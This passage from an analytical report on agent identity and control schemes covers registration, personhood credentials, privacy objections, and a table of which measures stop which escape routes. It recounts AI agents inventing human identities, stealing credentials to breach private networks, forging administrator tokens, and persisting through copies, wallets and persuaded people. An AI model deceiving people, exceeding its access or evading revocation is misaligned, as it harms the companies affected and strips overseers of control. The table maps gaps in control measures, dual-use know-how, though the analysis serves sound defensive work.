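A service that refuses unregistered agents still has to admit people. The office assistant, working in the manager's browser with the manager's cookie, looks like the manager to the service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that agents which operate a browser bypass the permission checks that services have built for programs. A rule against unregistered agents therefore catches only those that identify themselves as agents. Agents do not always do so, and in July Mythos 5 invented several human identities.

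To close this gap, a service would have to refuse any requester that could not prove it was either a registered agent or a person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, which would limit how many false identities an agent could run.

A person can still lend or sell such a credential to an agent. The assistant can also ask a colleague to cancel a meeting, and she will pass every test of personhood.

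#### Stolen credentials that look valid

An agent that steals a registered agent's key can send requests with a valid signature and a real registration, so the service can't tell that it should refuse them. At Hugging Face, the agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network, and from there they bypassed the network protections around its code.

AULA's defenders can reply that a thief gains only what the stolen agent's clauses allow. The July evidence partly supports this, since narrow permissions stopped one agent on a compromised Hugging Face machine from reading the cluster's secrets. Keys kept in secure hardware are also harder to steal. But anyone who obtained a key that the registry uses to sign its records might be able to register any agent they liked, just as the agents at OpenAI used Artifactory's key to make administrator's tokens.

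How well AULA would withstand such attacks is unknown. The paper leaves a formal specification, a threat model and empirical testing to later work. So far it supports AULA only with legal and technical arguments, whereas Khan and Santos-Grueiro had to run widely used software to find faults in it.

### Objections from privacy and open access

Identifying every agent could make it possible to track the people who use them. Someone who asks an assistant about an illness or a union may not want the websites it visits to link those questions to each other, let alone to a name. If a registry or gateway evaluates each act, its operator could also build up a record of what people have their agents do.

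A narrower design reduces the problem by using a signature that identifies the operator but not the user. The operator can keep a record linking the two for investigators who have a legal right to it. This hides users' identities from websites but requires users to trust the operator. It also gives less protection to someone who runs an agent on a home computer, because that person is both operator and user.

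Advocates of open access worry about who would compile the lists. If large sites admit only operators they recognise, they may shut out a student's research program or a small archive along with malicious agents. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Google engineers proposed letting websites request a signed statement about a visitor's device and software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that this would harm the openness of the web, and Google dropped the proposal later that year.

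*Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues the opposite, that robust authentication of web agents will help protect the open web from "lockdown". Sites that cannot tell a useful agent from a harmful one may put everything behind a login. Both positions have some truth, and which risk is greater depends on what the visitor is trying to do. Reading a public page rarely harms the site. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI depended mostly on opening accounts, publishing software, moving money and writing to strangers. A site could require identification for these actions and still let anonymous visitors read its public pages.

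### Which measure closes which route

The table assumes that the owner set up the outbound limits and the gateway before the agent misbehaved, that no listed service relays forbidden requests, and that the owner has cancelled the agent's registration. "Registration" refers only to services that take part. The table leaves out remedies that each address only one route, such as fences for queued jobs, a new signing key after a theft, and call-backs for requests to staff.

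| Route | Revocation and short-lived tokens | Outbound limits | Key-holding gateway | Registration | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and sessions the owner knows of | stopped after a delay | stopped at unlisted services | stopped at the next request | stopped, unless the agent poses as a person | stopped |
| Jobs already queued elsewhere | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
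| Sub-agents with their own tokens | stopped if the service checks the chain | stopped at unlisted services, if they run behind the boundary | stopped if they use the same gateway | stopped if their registration depends on the agent's | stopped if they use the same model access |
| Credentials the agent found | stopped once someone identifies and cancels them | stopped at unlisted services | stopped if the gateway removes them | stopped, unless they belong to a person or a registered agent | stopped |
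| Tokens the agent forged | not stopped | stopped at unlisted services | stopped if the gateway removes them | stopped, unless they imitate a person or a registered agent | stopped |
| Accounts the agent opened | not stopped | stopped at unlisted services | stopped if the gateway removes their logins | stopped, unless the agent poses as a person | unused, but still open |
| Money in the agent's own wallet | not stopped | stopped if no listed service passes on payments | stopped only if the gateway alone holds the wallet's key | refused by regulated firms, not by bitcoin's network | unspent, but still there |
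| People the agent persuades | not stopped | stopped only if the limits cover messages | stopped only if the gateway controls messages | not stopped | no new messages, but earlier ones may still work |
| A copy running on outside machines | loses only the credentials the owner cancels | not stopped | has none of the gateway's keys | refused, unless it has a valid identity or poses as a person | not stopped if it has its own model |
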